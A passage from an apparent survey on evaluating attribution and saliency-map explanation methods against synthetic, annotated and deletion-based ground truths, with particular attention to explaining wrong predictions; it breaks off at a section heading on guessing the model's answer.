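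To prevent this, Zhou and colleagues made the original content of the photographs less useful. In a task with two classes, they kept each photograph's label with probability r and swapped it otherwise. A network that relies only on the original content can then expect an accuracy of at most

max(r, 1 − r)

They then altered the photographs according to the new labels, for instance by adding a watermark to one class. Any network that clearly beats the limit must be using the alteration. With r = 0.5, the limit is 50%, and the probability of reaching 95% accuracy by luck on 200 test photographs is less than 1 in 10⁴⁰.

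They also allowed for networks that rely on the absence of a watermark. Suppose one class has a watermark at the top edge and the other has one at the bottom. A network can recognise the second class just by checking that the top edge is blank, so a map that highlights the top edge may be correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every region that any of the alterations could have changed. This works because their watermarks have fixed positions, unlike the boxes in SMERF.

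In their first experiment with images, they trained 100 networks to distinguish pairs of similar bird species, with r = 0.5 and one of five alterations: a watermark, blur, noise, or a change of brightness or hue. They kept the 70% of networks that were more than 95% accurate. These networks relied almost entirely on the alteration, so nearly all of a map's score should have fallen in the altered region. None of the five methods did this consistently. The best was SHAP, which divides the prediction among the features by a rule from game theory. On average, it put 69% of its score in an altered region that covered 40% of the image, compared with about 40% for a random map.

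The swapped labels also lead a network that follows the watermark to name the wrong species in half of the photographs. These answers come close to being wrong predictions with a known cause. Zhou and colleagues average their scores over all test images in each class, so their figures do not show whether the methods did worse on the misnamed birds.

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, used a different task, in which a network answers questions about computer-generated scenes. A question such as "What colour is the small cube?" makes it clear which object matters. They compared ten explanation methods, and some of their results contradicted earlier comparisons. The object in the question is a less reliable ground truth when the network gives the wrong colour, because the network may have relied on a different object.

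### Do models use the features that produce the label?

The person who generates a synthetic dataset knows what determines each label. This may not be the model's reason, because a model can learn any pattern that gives the right answers. Research on graph neural networks shows how far the model's reason can differ from the intended one. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule, and an explanation is usually a small part of the graph.

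A popular benchmark uses a random graph of 300 nodes with 80 "houses" attached and some random edges added. Each house is a square of four nodes with a fifth on top as the roof. The network must classify each node as the top, a shoulder or the bottom of a house, or as outside any house. Several papers took the whole house as the correct explanation. Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, tested this by showing a trained network only parts of the house. For the left shoulder, the square alone or the triangle alone led to the right answer in nearly all cases, and the network's confidence was about as high as with the whole house. An explanation containing only the triangle would score badly for leaving out edges that the network may not have needed.

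They suggest searching for the smallest pattern that gives a confident, correct prediction and using it as the ground truth for that network. This is better than assuming that the network needs the whole house, but it has the same weakness as Carter and colleagues' small sets of pixels. Two different patterns were enough here, and the search cannot show which one the network used. It also provides no reference for wrong predictions, because it looks only for correct ones.

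Himmelhuber and colleagues also found that knowledge of the planted house had influenced the scoring. Researchers often cut the explanations down to six edges, the number in a house, but someone explaining a real graph would not know the right number. When Himmelhuber and colleagues allowed 20 edges, the share of the house that a method called GNNExplainer recovered for top nodes rose from 65% to 98%. They then gave the network only the part of the graph that an explanation had selected. With three different methods, the network's prediction changed in 18%, 19% and 39% of cases, which suggests that these explanations had left out something the prediction depended on.

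Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) generalise the problem in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*. Several patterns may each justify the right label, and a network may have learned only one of them. A weak network may have learned something else, in which case comparing an explanation with the planted pattern does not measure the explanation's quality. *BAGEL* (2022), another benchmark for graph networks, also warns that it is not always clear whether a model used the supposed ground truth.

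To allow for several valid patterns, Agarwal and colleagues compare an explanation with each of them and keep the best result:

accuracy = highest IoU between the explanation and any valid pattern

In one example from chemistry, a carbon ring with an NH₂ or NO₂ group can mark a molecule as likely to cause mutations. An explanation that highlights either pattern gets full marks. This is fairer than accepting only one of them, but if a molecule contains both and the network relied on NO₂, an explanation that highlights NH₂ still scores 100%. The measure tests whether the explanation gives a valid reason for the label, which may not be the network's reason.

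### Measuring what the model uses

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, draw this distinction explicitly. One kind of ground truth consists of the features that determine the label. The other consists of the features that influence the model's prediction, even if the model has learned the wrong relationship. They chose the second kind and measured it by changing the input:

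importance of part j = (model's output for the whole input) − (model's output without part j)

The method is based on FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds made by Hesse and colleagues in 2023. Each bird has a body, beak, eye, feet, tail and wings, and each species has its own combination. Removing a part from an ordinary photograph leaves a hole unlike anything in the model's training data, and the model's response to the hole may distort the result. The FunnyBirds generator can draw the background behind the removed part, and the training data include birds with missing parts.

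Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended this to three other kinds of data. The first was black-and-white silhouettes of the birds. The second was the distance from the centre to each point on a bird's outline, recorded as a series of numbers like a measurement over time. The third was tabular data with three columns, where a formula determines the label and the intervention lowers one value by a single small step. They tested nine methods, though not all on every kind of data. The table shows how well the importance values matched the ground truth, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match).

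| Method | Silhouettes | Series | Table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions | – | 0.386 | – |
| T-SHAP, windows | – | 0.424 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

On the silhouettes, the differences between methods were small compared with the variation between images. LIME came last, but it had the best score, 0.932, on a second measure, which tests how well a map separates relevant pixels from randomly chosen ones. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME works with whole segments of the image, which separate the bird from the background. It found the bird but not the parts of the bird that mattered, so it would have scored well against a human-drawn box around the bird.

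The gradient was almost certain to get its near-perfect score on the table, because it is nearly the same calculation as the ground truth. A gradient measures how much the output changes when an input changes very slightly, and the ground truth for the table is the change in output after one small step. If the researchers had set each value to zero instead, another method might have scored highest. Even a ground truth taken from the model depends on what researchers choose to change and by how much.

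Removing one part at a time can also miss parts that matter when one can substitute for another. If a model recognises a species from either its wings or its tail, removing only one of them doesn't change the prediction. Each then gets an importance of zero, although the model would fail if both were removed.

Despite these problems, this approach suits wrong predictions better than the planted rules do. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that the importance of a part is well defined even when the model is inaccurate. If a model mistakes one species for another, an experimenter can remove the tail and see how much the score for the wrong species falls, without a human annotation or a correct label. The researchers had many errors to test this way, because their model for the series had a recall of only 0.63 and so probably misclassified more than a third of the cases. However, they averaged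 the results over right and wrong predictions together.

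## Do expert annotations or written rationales solve the problem?

Experimenters can remove a wing from a computer-generated bird and redraw the background behind it, but they cannot edit an ordinary photograph, an X-ray or a film review as cleanly. For such data, many researchers have instead tried to improve the human annotation. A bounding box is a crude record of what a person considers important, and marks from many people, expert outlines or written reasons might be better.

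### Marks from many people

Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, replaced the single outline with the combined marks of ten people. They hired annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and told them which object each photograph showed. The annotators circled the areas they thought best explained the object. The researchers overlaid the ten drawings, so a pixel's value rises with the number of people who circled it. The collection covers 1,100 photographs, 200 newsgroup messages and 200 film reviews.

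An outline gives every pixel of a cat the same importance. In the combined marks, an animal's face tends to count for more than its body because more people circled it. If a map highlights only a sheep's face, comparing it with the combined marks would therefore be fairer than comparing it with an outline.

Another approach is to record which regions of a picture people need to see, instead of asking them what matters. Mohseni and colleagues describe a study by Das and colleagues in which people saw a blurred picture with a question about it and sharpened regions until they could answer.

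To score an attribution map against the combined marks, Mohseni and colleagues scaled both to run from 0 to 1 and compared them pixel by pixel:

score = 1 − average of |map value − annotation value| over all pixels

This avoids choosing a threshold, which IoU requires, but it makes the score depend heavily on the size of the marked areas. Suppose the map and the annotation are each 1 in a different tenth of the picture and 0 elsewhere. They do not overlap, yet the average difference is only 0.2, so the score is 0.8.

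The researchers tried this on Grad-CAM maps for 100 photographs of cats and dogs. Scores against the combined marks were close to scores against plain outlines, with a correlation of 0.896. They then asked 200 other people to rate from 1 to 10 how well "the AI" was explaining the object in each heatmap. The ratings correlated more with the scores based on combined marks (0.428) than with those based on outlines (0.268).

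The combined marks therefore predicted people's opinions better, but not well. Based on the squared correlations, the two scores account for about 18% and 7% of the variation in ratings. The weaker correlation also has the smaller reported p-value, which should not happen if both correlations come from the same 100 photographs.

Agreement with ratings is evidence of plausibility. Mohseni and colleagues say that their benchmark assumes explanations are faithful and does not test whether they are. They also deleted everything annotators had circled outside the object's exact outline, to correct for unsteady hands. This would remove any context someone had circled on purpose, such as the rails under a train. A map that highlights the rails would then score lower, even if all ten annotators considered them important and the network used them.

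The ratings were biased too. Nobody rated a heatmap below 3, although several scored under 0.3 against both references. Most of those heatmaps covered only one animal in a photograph with more than one cat or dog. People also gave lower ratings to LIME's blocky maps than to Grad-CAM's smooth ones for the same photographs and network.

People were more critical of a map that left out part of the object than of one that highlighted the background. This is the most serious bias for explaining errors, because a highlighted background is often the only sign that a network has a bad reason for its answer. Some of the difference may come from the photographs, since several of the maps that highlighted a lot of background were of small objects.

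### Who decides what to mark?

Ten people's combined marks still depend on who those people were and what the researchers asked them to do. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that every ground truth results from choices like these, and that a different choice would have produced a different one. They write about machine-learning data in general, but the argument applies equally to boxes and outlines.

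One of their examples is a well-known mushroom dataset compiled from a field guide. The guide listed the edibility of some species as unknown, and the dataset labelled these "poisonous". That is sensible for someone picking mushrooms to eat, but later users could no longer tell which mushrooms were known to be poisonous. In another example, researchers trained a network to recognise 14 types of terrain on Mars and got 74% accuracy. When they merged the types into 5 and trained a new network, accuracy rose to 92%. The choice between the two sets of labels depends on which distinctions someone planning a rover landing needs, since neither set is the correct one.

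Expert annotations do not solve the problem. Högberg and colleagues describe two common assumptions about experts, that they are "oracles" who are always right or "sensors" who record facts neutrally. Both assumptions fail because radiologists disagree with each other, and the same radiologist may judge the same image differently on another day.

Researchers usually settle disagreements between annotators by majority vote, which hides them. Suppose ten people mark the tiger shark that ResNet-18 mistook for a hammerhead, and six mark the head while four mark the tail. A majority vote keeps only the head, so a map that peaks on the tail counts as a miss. Averaging the marks would keep the tail with a value of 0.4. But neither method explains the answer "hammerhead", because all ten people were marking a tiger shark.

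Högberg and colleagues recommend building several ground truths for the same problem and comparing the results. This is easy with ten sets of marks for each picture. Researchers can score the same explanation methods against different groups of annotators, and if the ranking changes, they should not trust it. A stable ranking could still be wrong, because annotators can all miss the same features. For example, no annotator would mark the surname Kolstad as a sign of electronics, however many took part.

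Keeping the minority's marks could still help with some errors. When a network answers "motor scooter" and the label is "moped", a few annotators might have chosen "motor scooter" too, and their marks would provide a reference for the predicted class. Such cases may be common, because many of the misjudged ImageNet photographs had debatable labels. For a plain mistake, such as the trailer truck that the network called a harvester, no annotator would have chosen the network's answer.

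### How well do maps match radiologists' outlines?

For CheXlocalize, a 2022 benchmark, two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience outlined ten kinds of finding in 668 chest X-rays. The findings include an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, and support devices such as pacemakers and tubes. Three other radiologists then outlined the same X-rays and marked the most representative point of each finding. Comparing the two groups shows how well a person would score under the same rules.

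The CheXlocalize team tested seven attribution methods. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet121 network generally did best, so they compared that combination with the three radiologists, using the first two radiologists' outlines as the reference:

| Grad-CAM compared with the three radiologists | IoU | Hit rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average over ten findings | 24.0% lower | 29.4% lower |
| Lung lesions, the largest gap | 76.2% lower | 65.9% lower |
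| Findings on which Grad-CAM was significantly worse | 5 | 7 |
| Findings on which Grad-CAM was significantly better | 2 | 0 |

A network could detect a finding very accurately and still produce poor maps for it. For support devices, the area under the curve was 0.969 out of 1, but the hit rate was 0.355 and the IoU was 0.163. This may be partly because Grad-CAM's maps are coarse. Each map has 14 × 14 cells, which the researchers stretched over X-rays about 2,000 pixels wide, so one cell covers roughly 143 × 143 pixels. A thin tube can pass through a cell and fill very little of it. Scores were also generally lower for small, elongated or irregular findings. A low score for a tube may therefore reflect the map's resolution rather than a bad reason for the prediction.

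Grad-CAM beat the three radiologists on atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and on consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces. These results depend as much on the radiologists as on Grad-CAM. In an early version of the study, the IoU between the two groups' outlines of atelectasis was only 0.122. Even for an enlarged heart, where they agreed most, it was 0.720 in the later version.

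The CheXlocalize team suggest that clinicians use some discretion in deciding where a finding's edges lie, and that training differs between countries and hospitals. The groups agreed much better on single points. For four findings, the three radiologists' points fell inside the reference outline more than 90% of the time. For X-rays, then, the pointing game relies on a judgement on which experts can often agree, while IoU also penalises differences in how they draw edges.

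### What if the finding is not there?

The radiologists outlined a finding only if the reference labels listed it as present. A network that checks an X-ray for ten findings makes a separate yes-or-no decision about each, so it can be wrong in two ways, and the outlines are a poor reference for both:

| | Finding present | Finding absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network reports the finding | An outline exists and matches the decision | False positive: no outline exists |
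| Network does not report it | False negative: an outline exists, but the map explains a low score | No outline, and usually no map to check |

Suppose a network predicts a pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall, because the X-ray shows the kind of chest tube that doctors use to treat one. If the treatment has already worked, the prediction is a false positive. A doctor would want the map to highlight the tube, since this would reveal the mistake. The radiologists outlined the tube under "support devices" but outlined nothing under "pneumothorax", so, as with the hammerhead, the map has nothing to match. A map that highlights the tube gets an IoU of 0, the same as a map that highlights an empty corner of the picture, and neither can score a hit in the pointing game.

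Even a real finding can be hard to outline when the evidence for it is something missing from the image. The CheXlocalize team point out that radiologists recognise a pneumothorax partly by the lack of normal lung tissue near the edge of the chest.

For their main results, the team kept only cases with both a reference outline and a result from the attribution method, so that classification errors would not count against the methods. This removes false positives, but it may not remove false negatives from the hit rate. Every map has a highest point, even when the network failed to detect the finding, so some of the misses counted against a method may come from these cases.

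The team also ran an analysis that included both kinds of error, covering 2,365 combinations of an X-ray and a finding. The early version of the study counted 1,534 combinations in which the finding was present, which leaves about 830, or 35%, as false positives with no outline. The share was higher for lung lesions, since the analysis included 50 cases but only 14 X-rays showed a lesion. These figures do not give the error rate in a clinic, because the team set the cut-off for reporting a finding to maximise IoU.

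In this analysis, heatmaps overlapped the outlines more when the network was more confident. The correlation was positive for every finding and 0.285 overall. The team suggest that heatmaps may be safer for doctors to use when the network makes a confident positive prediction.

Some of this correlation comes from how they calculated the scores. When the network's probability fell below the cut-off, they replaced the map with an empty one, so any finding that was present got an IoU of 0 regardless of what the original map showed. This problem does not arise for hits and misses on X-rays with an outline, and there confidence was positively related to hits for only four of the ten findings.

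The result also gives little reason to trust the map of a confident false positive, since the map's IoU is 0 whatever it highlights. In the experiments with photographs, people with heatmaps found confident errors hardest to catch.

### One explanation method, three networks

The CheXlocalize team acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the networks or the attribution methods caused the low scores. Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues argue in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) that such scores mainly measure the quality of the network. To show this, they changed the network and kept the explanation method the same.

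They trained a DenseNet-121 on chest X-rays, then made two altered versions by training it further on the 668 outlined X-rays. For the first version, they rewarded Grad-CAM maps that matched the outlines, much as Fel and colleagues trained networks to match the ClickMe maps. For the second, they reversed the outlines, so training rewarded maps that highlighted everything outside them. They scored all three networks on X-rays they had not used for training. The table shows how well the networks detected two findings, measured by the area under the curve (AUC), and how often Grad-CAM's highest point fell inside the radiologists' outline. The second finding is a widening of the central part of the chest, which contains the heart.

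| Network | Atelectasis, AUC | Atelectasis, hit rate | Enlarged cardiomediastinum, AUC | Enlarged cardiomediastinum, hit rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Trained to match the outlines | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Trained to avoid the outlines | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

For enlarged cardiomediastinum, the two altered networks are equally accurate by AUC, but Grad-CAM's hit rate is 0.93 on one and 0.00 on the other. Anyone who judged Grad-CAM by these hit rates would call it excellent or useless depending on which network they tested.

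Baniecki and colleagues draw two slightly different conclusions from this. In their summary, they say that such tests mainly evaluate the model, not the explanation method. In their conclusion, they say that the tests mainly evaluate the "model–explanation pipeline", meaning the two combined. The experiment supports the second statement better, because training the networks to produce particular maps may have changed the maps without changing what the networks based their predictions on. In that case, Grad-CAM's faithfulness changed, and the score reflects that too.

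The scores can also vary without deliberate manipulation. The early version of the CheXlocalize study reported a hit rate of 0.761 for Grad-CAM on enlarged cardiomediastinum, about twice the 0.36 that Baniecki and colleagues got with their original network. Baniecki and colleagues acknowledge that their results differ from the published CheXlocalize results, and suggest that the differences come from details of how the networks were trained and the maps computed. The two teams also tested different X-rays, and the CheXlocalize team averaged the maps of many trained networks.

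A jump from 0.00 to 0.93 is an extreme case, however. Baniecki and colleagues went on to test three types of network with four other explanation methods. They trained each combination once to match the outlines and once to avoid them, then measured the difference in

rank accuracy = (number of the k highest-scoring pixels inside the outline) / k

where k is the number of pixels in the outline. The largest difference was 0.243, for a vision transformer called Swin explained with SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture. The network's AUC hardly changed (0.724 and 0.723). For most combinations, the difference was below 0.10. With layer-wise relevance propagation it was close to zero, but the researchers say that the training worked poorly for this method. They trained each network only once, so chance may explain some of the differences between combinations.

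A network's disagreement with experts may also be useful. Baniecki and colleagues cite Makino and colleagues (2022), who found that networks reading medical images rely on different features from those that people choose as important. Baniecki and colleagues add that this difference is often desirable, because doctors may want a model to show them a pattern they did not know about. If explanations were scored against a radiologist's outline, such a pattern would count as an error.

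Grading the combination is still useful for some purposes. Several companies sell software that uses heatmaps to show doctors where a finding is. If a radiologist's outline shows that the heatmap highlights the wrong place, a buyer has a reason to reject the product, whichever part of it is at fault.

### Do reasons in words work better?

The rationales in *ERASER* and similar collections mark the exact words that support a label, and those words often carry more meaning than a patch of pixels. Mohseni and colleagues asked ten people to read each film review and "select words and phrases which explain the positive (or negative) sentiment". The instruction names the correct label, so the annotators look only for reasons for that label.

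An invented film review reads, "The acting is superb and the photography is lovely, but the plot is dull and the ending drags." The label is "negative", and the annotators mark "dull" and "drags" as the rationale. A classifier predicts "positive" because of "superb" and "lovely". A faithful explanation of this prediction highlights those two words, so its precision and recall against the human rationale are both 0. An unfaithful explanation that highlights "dull" and "drags" gets 1 for both, although these words are evidence against the prediction.

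The score can also depend on how researchers treat negative values. Many methods give a word a negative score when it lowers the output for the target class. Suppose "dull" has a score of −0.6 for "positive" and "superb" has a score of +0.5. If researchers keep the signs, "superb" ranks first and the explanation counts as a miss. If they rank words by absolute value, "dull" ranks first and the same explanation counts as a hit. That hit does not show that the method found the reason for the error, because "dull" lowered the output for "positive" more than any other word did.

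Annotators could instead mark the evidence for both labels. They would then mark "superb" and "lovely" as reasons to call the review positive, and a faithful explanation of the wrong prediction would get a perfect score. This would help with reviews that contain both good and bad opinions. It would not help if the classifier had relied on a director's name that appeared mostly in positive reviews, since few annotators would mark a name. It is also less useful when the text contains no sensible evidence for the wrong label.

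People can also disagree over whether a statement is positive or negative without anyone being careless, as Högberg and colleagues note. If six out of ten people call the invented review negative and four call it positive, a majority vote counts the classifier's answer of "positive" as an error. The four could have given reasons for that answer, but a dataset that keeps only the majority's reasons has none to compare with the classifier's explanation.

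Some annotators write a sentence to justify the label instead of marking words. A written rationale can express a reason that no single word in the text contains, such as a missing fact. Consider a task in which a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first:

- First sentence: "A man is repairing a bicycle."
- Second sentence: "A man is outdoors."

The correct answer is that the second sentence may or may not be true. An annotator explains, "The man could be repairing the bicycle indoors." Suppose a language model wrongly answers that the second sentence follows, and explains, "The man would be repairing the bicycle outdoors." Six of its eight words match the annotator's, so a measure based on shared words gives it a high score, even though the two explanations support different answers. A measure based on meaning would give it a low score. Yet the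 model's explanation may accurately describe its mistake, which was to assume that people repair bicycles outside.

A language model could also give the wrong answer and then write the annotator's sentence word for word. This explanation would get a perfect score on both measures, although it is a reason to reject the answer it is supposed to explain.

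## How else can explanations of wrong predictions be scored?

Some tests score the map for whatever class the model predicted, without using human annotations. To establish what the map should highlight, they use inputs built from pieces with known labels, a rule of grammar, measurements of the model's output on altered inputs, or people's guesses of the model's answer from the explanation.

### Documents and pictures made of parts

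One of the hybrid documents that Poerner and colleagues built might join a sentence about resistors to nine others about hockey, medicine or motorcycles. Their scoring rule, as a formula, is

hit = 1 if the top word comes from a message with the predicted label, and 0 otherwise

The reference changes with the prediction, so the map should peak in the sentence about resistors if the network answers "electronics" and in a sentence about hockey if it answers "hockey". The rule also accepts clues that people overlook. For example, a map that ranks the surname Kolstad first scores a hit for "electronics" as long as the name came from an electronics post.

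Poerner and colleagues tested five networks on newsgroup messages and five on Yelp reviews, which are either positive or negative. On the newsgroups, LIMSSE with scores got 83% to 89%, layer-wise relevance propagation 79% to 89%, and a random word 19% to 22%. On the reviews, LIMSSE got 91% to 94%, but a random word got 66% to 70%, probably because most words in a document often share the label the network predicts. A simple gradient map, which measures how strongly a word affects the class score but not in which direction, did no better than a random word, at 61% to 70%.

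This test still excludes the clearest errors. Poerner and colleagues discarded the newsgroup documents for which a network predicted a newsgroup that none of the ten sentences came from, 14% to 20% of the total. They discarded fewer than 0.1% of the review documents, because ten sentences nearly always include one from a review with the predicted label. Every document they kept had at least one sentence from a source with the predicted label, so the prediction was debatable at worst.

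Suppose a network predicts "electronics" because of one of Kolstad's two appearances outside the electronics posts. If the document has no sentence from an electronics post, the experimenter discards it. Otherwise, a faithful map still peaks on the name, which is in the wrong sentence, so the map counts as a miss. The test assumes that a model's evidence for a class comes from text with that label, which is not true when the clue is misleading.

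Böhle and colleagues (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, applied the same idea to pictures. They arranged nine small photographs of different classes in a 3 × 3 grid and computed a map for each class. Much as in the energy-based pointing game, they measured the share of the map's positive scores that fell in that class's photograph. A perfect map scores 1, and one that spreads its scores evenly gets 1/9. They filled the grids with the photographs that scored highest for their true class, 500 from CIFAR-10 and 250 from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They reasoned that a map can't be expected to highlight a photograph that the network can't classify when shown it alone. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, used 2 × 2 grids and accepted only photographs that the network had classified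 with at least 99% confidence.

Both selections exclude wrong predictions, but the measure does not require this. An experimenter could put the tiger shark that ResNet-18 classified as a hammerhead into a grid with a sheep, a truck and a pizza, and compute the map for "hammerhead". The scores should then fall in the shark's cell, and nobody would have to draw a box for a hammerhead that is not in the photograph. However, the result would show only that the map finds the right photograph. It would be the same whether the map highlighted the shark's head or its tail, which may have caused the mistake.

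The class score being explained must also not depend on the other cells in the grid. Rao and colleagues show a grid with two breeds of dog in opposite corners, in which the second dog influenced the score for the first. A map that highlights both dogs may be faithful, yet it loses points. To prevent this, they rewired the network so that each cell has its own final classification stage, which no other cell can affect. In this setup, called DiFull, any importance a map assigns to another cell is an error by the explanation method, whatever the network predicts.

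They also put the same class in two opposite corners, to catch methods that highlight anything typical of a class whether or not the network used it. In the extended study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), Grad-CAM and most related methods gave importance to both copies, although only one could have influenced the output. Gradient methods were nearly perfect on this test, because the gradient for a disconnected cell is zero.

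On ordinary grids, the gradient methods did badly when computed for the input pixels, spreading their scores almost evenly over the cells. At the network's last spatial layer, where Grad-CAM normally works, integrated gradients did about as well as Grad-CAM. Some differences between methods in older comparisons may therefore come from applying them at different layers, since explaining only the last stage of a network is easier.

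### A rule of grammar

In Poerner and colleagues' test on verbs, a map counts as a hit if it peaks on a noun with the same grammatical number as the predicted verb. If a network is given "the children with the telescope" and wrongly predicts a singular verb, the map should peak on "telescope". Software can tag the nouns, so the researchers could score about 1.4 million correct predictions and about 20,000 wrong ones. The table gives the range of hit rates across four networks, in per cent.

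| Method | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 91–95 | 52–63 |
| DeepLIFT | 90–95 | 52–63 |
| LIMSSE, with scores | 74–82 | 52–55 |
| Gradient, strength only | 22–73 | 9–19 |
| Always the last word before the verb | 76–77 | 21–27 |
| Random word | 33 | 12–13 |

Every method does much worse on wrong predictions, partly because of how the test works. When the prediction is correct, the subject is normally a noun with the predicted number, so at least one word can score a hit. When the prediction is wrong, the subject has the other number, and the hit has to come from a different noun. "The dog near the gate" has no plural noun, so if a network predicts a plural verb after it, no map can score a hit. Poerner and colleagues do not report how many of the 20,000 sentences were like this, so nobody can tell how close 63% is to the best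 possible score.

The fall in the random baseline shows that suitable nouns are rarer in these sentences. One way to adjust for this is

adjusted score = (score − random score) / (1 − random score)

For relevance propagation on the GRU network, the adjusted score still drops from 0.93 on correct predictions to 0.52 on wrong ones. But the adjustment does not account for sentences in which a hit is impossible.

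A noun right before the verb, such as "telescope", could have misled the networks in at most about a quarter of the errors, because the last word before the verb was a noun with the predicted number in only 21% to 27% of them. In the other errors, the network may have relied on a noun further back or on a clue such as "few", which the rule does not recognise.

The methods themselves may also work less well on errors. Comparing the methods is more informative than looking at the drop in their scores, because an impossible sentence lowers every method's score equally. On the GRU, the strength-only gradient scored 9% on wrong predictions, below the 12% for a random word. It probably often highlighted the subject, which is important but counts against the wrong answer. A method's lead on correct predictions may largely disappear on wrong ones. LIMSSE was 9 to 21 points behind relevance propagation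 on correct predictions, depending on the network, but ranged from 10 points behind to 3 points ahead on wrong ones.

### Deleting what the map highlights

A more direct check is to remove the highlighted pixels and measure how the model's output changes. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two scores of this kind as an alternative to human boxes. Both use the order in which the map ranks the pixels:

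deletion score = average probability of the target class as the top-ranked pixels disappear from the picture

insertion score = average probability of the target class as the top-ranked pixels appear on a blank picture

A good map should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) defines these scores for any target class, so an experimenter can score the map for a wrong answer without knowing the right one.

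Suppose ResNet-18 gives "hammerhead" a probability of 0.90 and an experimenter deletes the photograph in five steps. With a map that ranks the tail first, the probability might fall to 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0, for a deletion score of 0.13. With a map that ranks the head first, it might fall to 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.20 and 0, for a score of 0.51. These numbers are invented, but the same procedure on the real photograph would test Cai's idea that the tail caused the mistake. Scores for different photographs are harder to compare, because an error that starts at 0.30 will probably have a lower score than one that starts at 0.90, even if both maps are equally good.

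It is easy to choose the wrong quantity to track when deleting pixels. Wang and Wang, in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, track the score of the true class, and other researchers track accuracy. For a misclassified picture, accuracy is already zero, so deletion can only leave it at zero or correct the answer. Wang and Wang also show that accuracy is a poor measure even for a linear classifier, because removing a pixel that adds equally to rival classes does not change which class scores highest. The corner pixel in their digits experiment is an example.

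Poerner and colleagues describe a 2016 test by Arras and colleagues that measures how many word deletions it takes to correct a text classifier's error. In documents that the network had misclassified, Arras and colleagues scored each word's support for the true class and deleted the lowest-scoring words first. If the explanation is good, the network should need few deletions to reach the right answer. In the invented film review that a classifier wrongly calls positive, "superb" and "lovely" should be deleted first. This is one of the few procedures that treats errors separately, and it shows which words kept the network from the right answer. Like all tests that delete words, it leaves broken sentences.

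### What if the altered input is the problem?

Deleting pixels leaves unfamiliar holes in the image, and these alone can lower the model's confidence. Wang and Wang demonstrated this on ImageNet with VGG-16. At first, the true class's score fell faster when they masked randomly chosen pixels than when they masked those Grad-CAM ranked highest, so a random map scored better on the deletion test than Grad-CAM. The advantage faded as they masked more pixels.

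They suspected that scattered holes lower the score more than one solid patch, because the gradient methods, which also pick isolated pixels, did better than the methods that pick connected areas. To check, they masked Grad-CAM's 15,000 to 30,000 highest-ranked pixels, out of 50,176 in a picture, in random order. This lowered the score faster than either Grad-CAM's own order or random pixels from the whole picture. A deletion score therefore mixes the effect of the pixels' content with the effect of their pattern. Replacing the pixels with noise instead of black did not solve the problem.

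Removing a patch may not remove its information. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* points out that the shape and position of the hole can still influence the network, as when the hole is shaped like a hammerhead's tail. Böhle and colleagues reduced this problem by deleting the least important pixels first and checking that the class score stayed high. This leaves the important regions intact for longer, but it mainly tests whether a map can identify unimportant pixels.

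*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) dealt with the unfamiliar inputs by retraining. In its test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), the experimenter removes the top-ranked share of pixels from every picture, trains a new network on the damaged pictures, and measures its accuracy. Because the new network has trained on pictures with such holes, if its accuracy still falls, the missing pixels must have held information that it could not find elsewhere. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each explanation method and each level of removal, so the test takes a lot of computation.

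Retraining also removes the decision that needed explaining, because the new network may recognise the shark correctly or mistake it for something else. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR reveals more about which features are informative in the dataset than about a particular model. Carter and colleagues found that pixels chosen for one network were of little use to another trained on the same data, which suggests that this difference can be large. ROAR therefore doesn't help score the explanation of a single error.

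It can also mislead when several features carry the same information, because accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), retrained networks on CIFAR-10 kept their accuracy until the top 70% of pixels, as ranked by integrated gradients, were missing. The maps may have been poor, or the remaining 30% may have been enough. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) warns that the retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue.

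In the same CIFAR-10 experiment, smoothing a method's maps improved its ROAR result to the level of Grad-CAM. The 2026 workshop version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and in a related test called ROAD. In tests without retraining, Wang and Wang found roughly the opposite bias, towards scattered pixels.

### Guessing the model's answer

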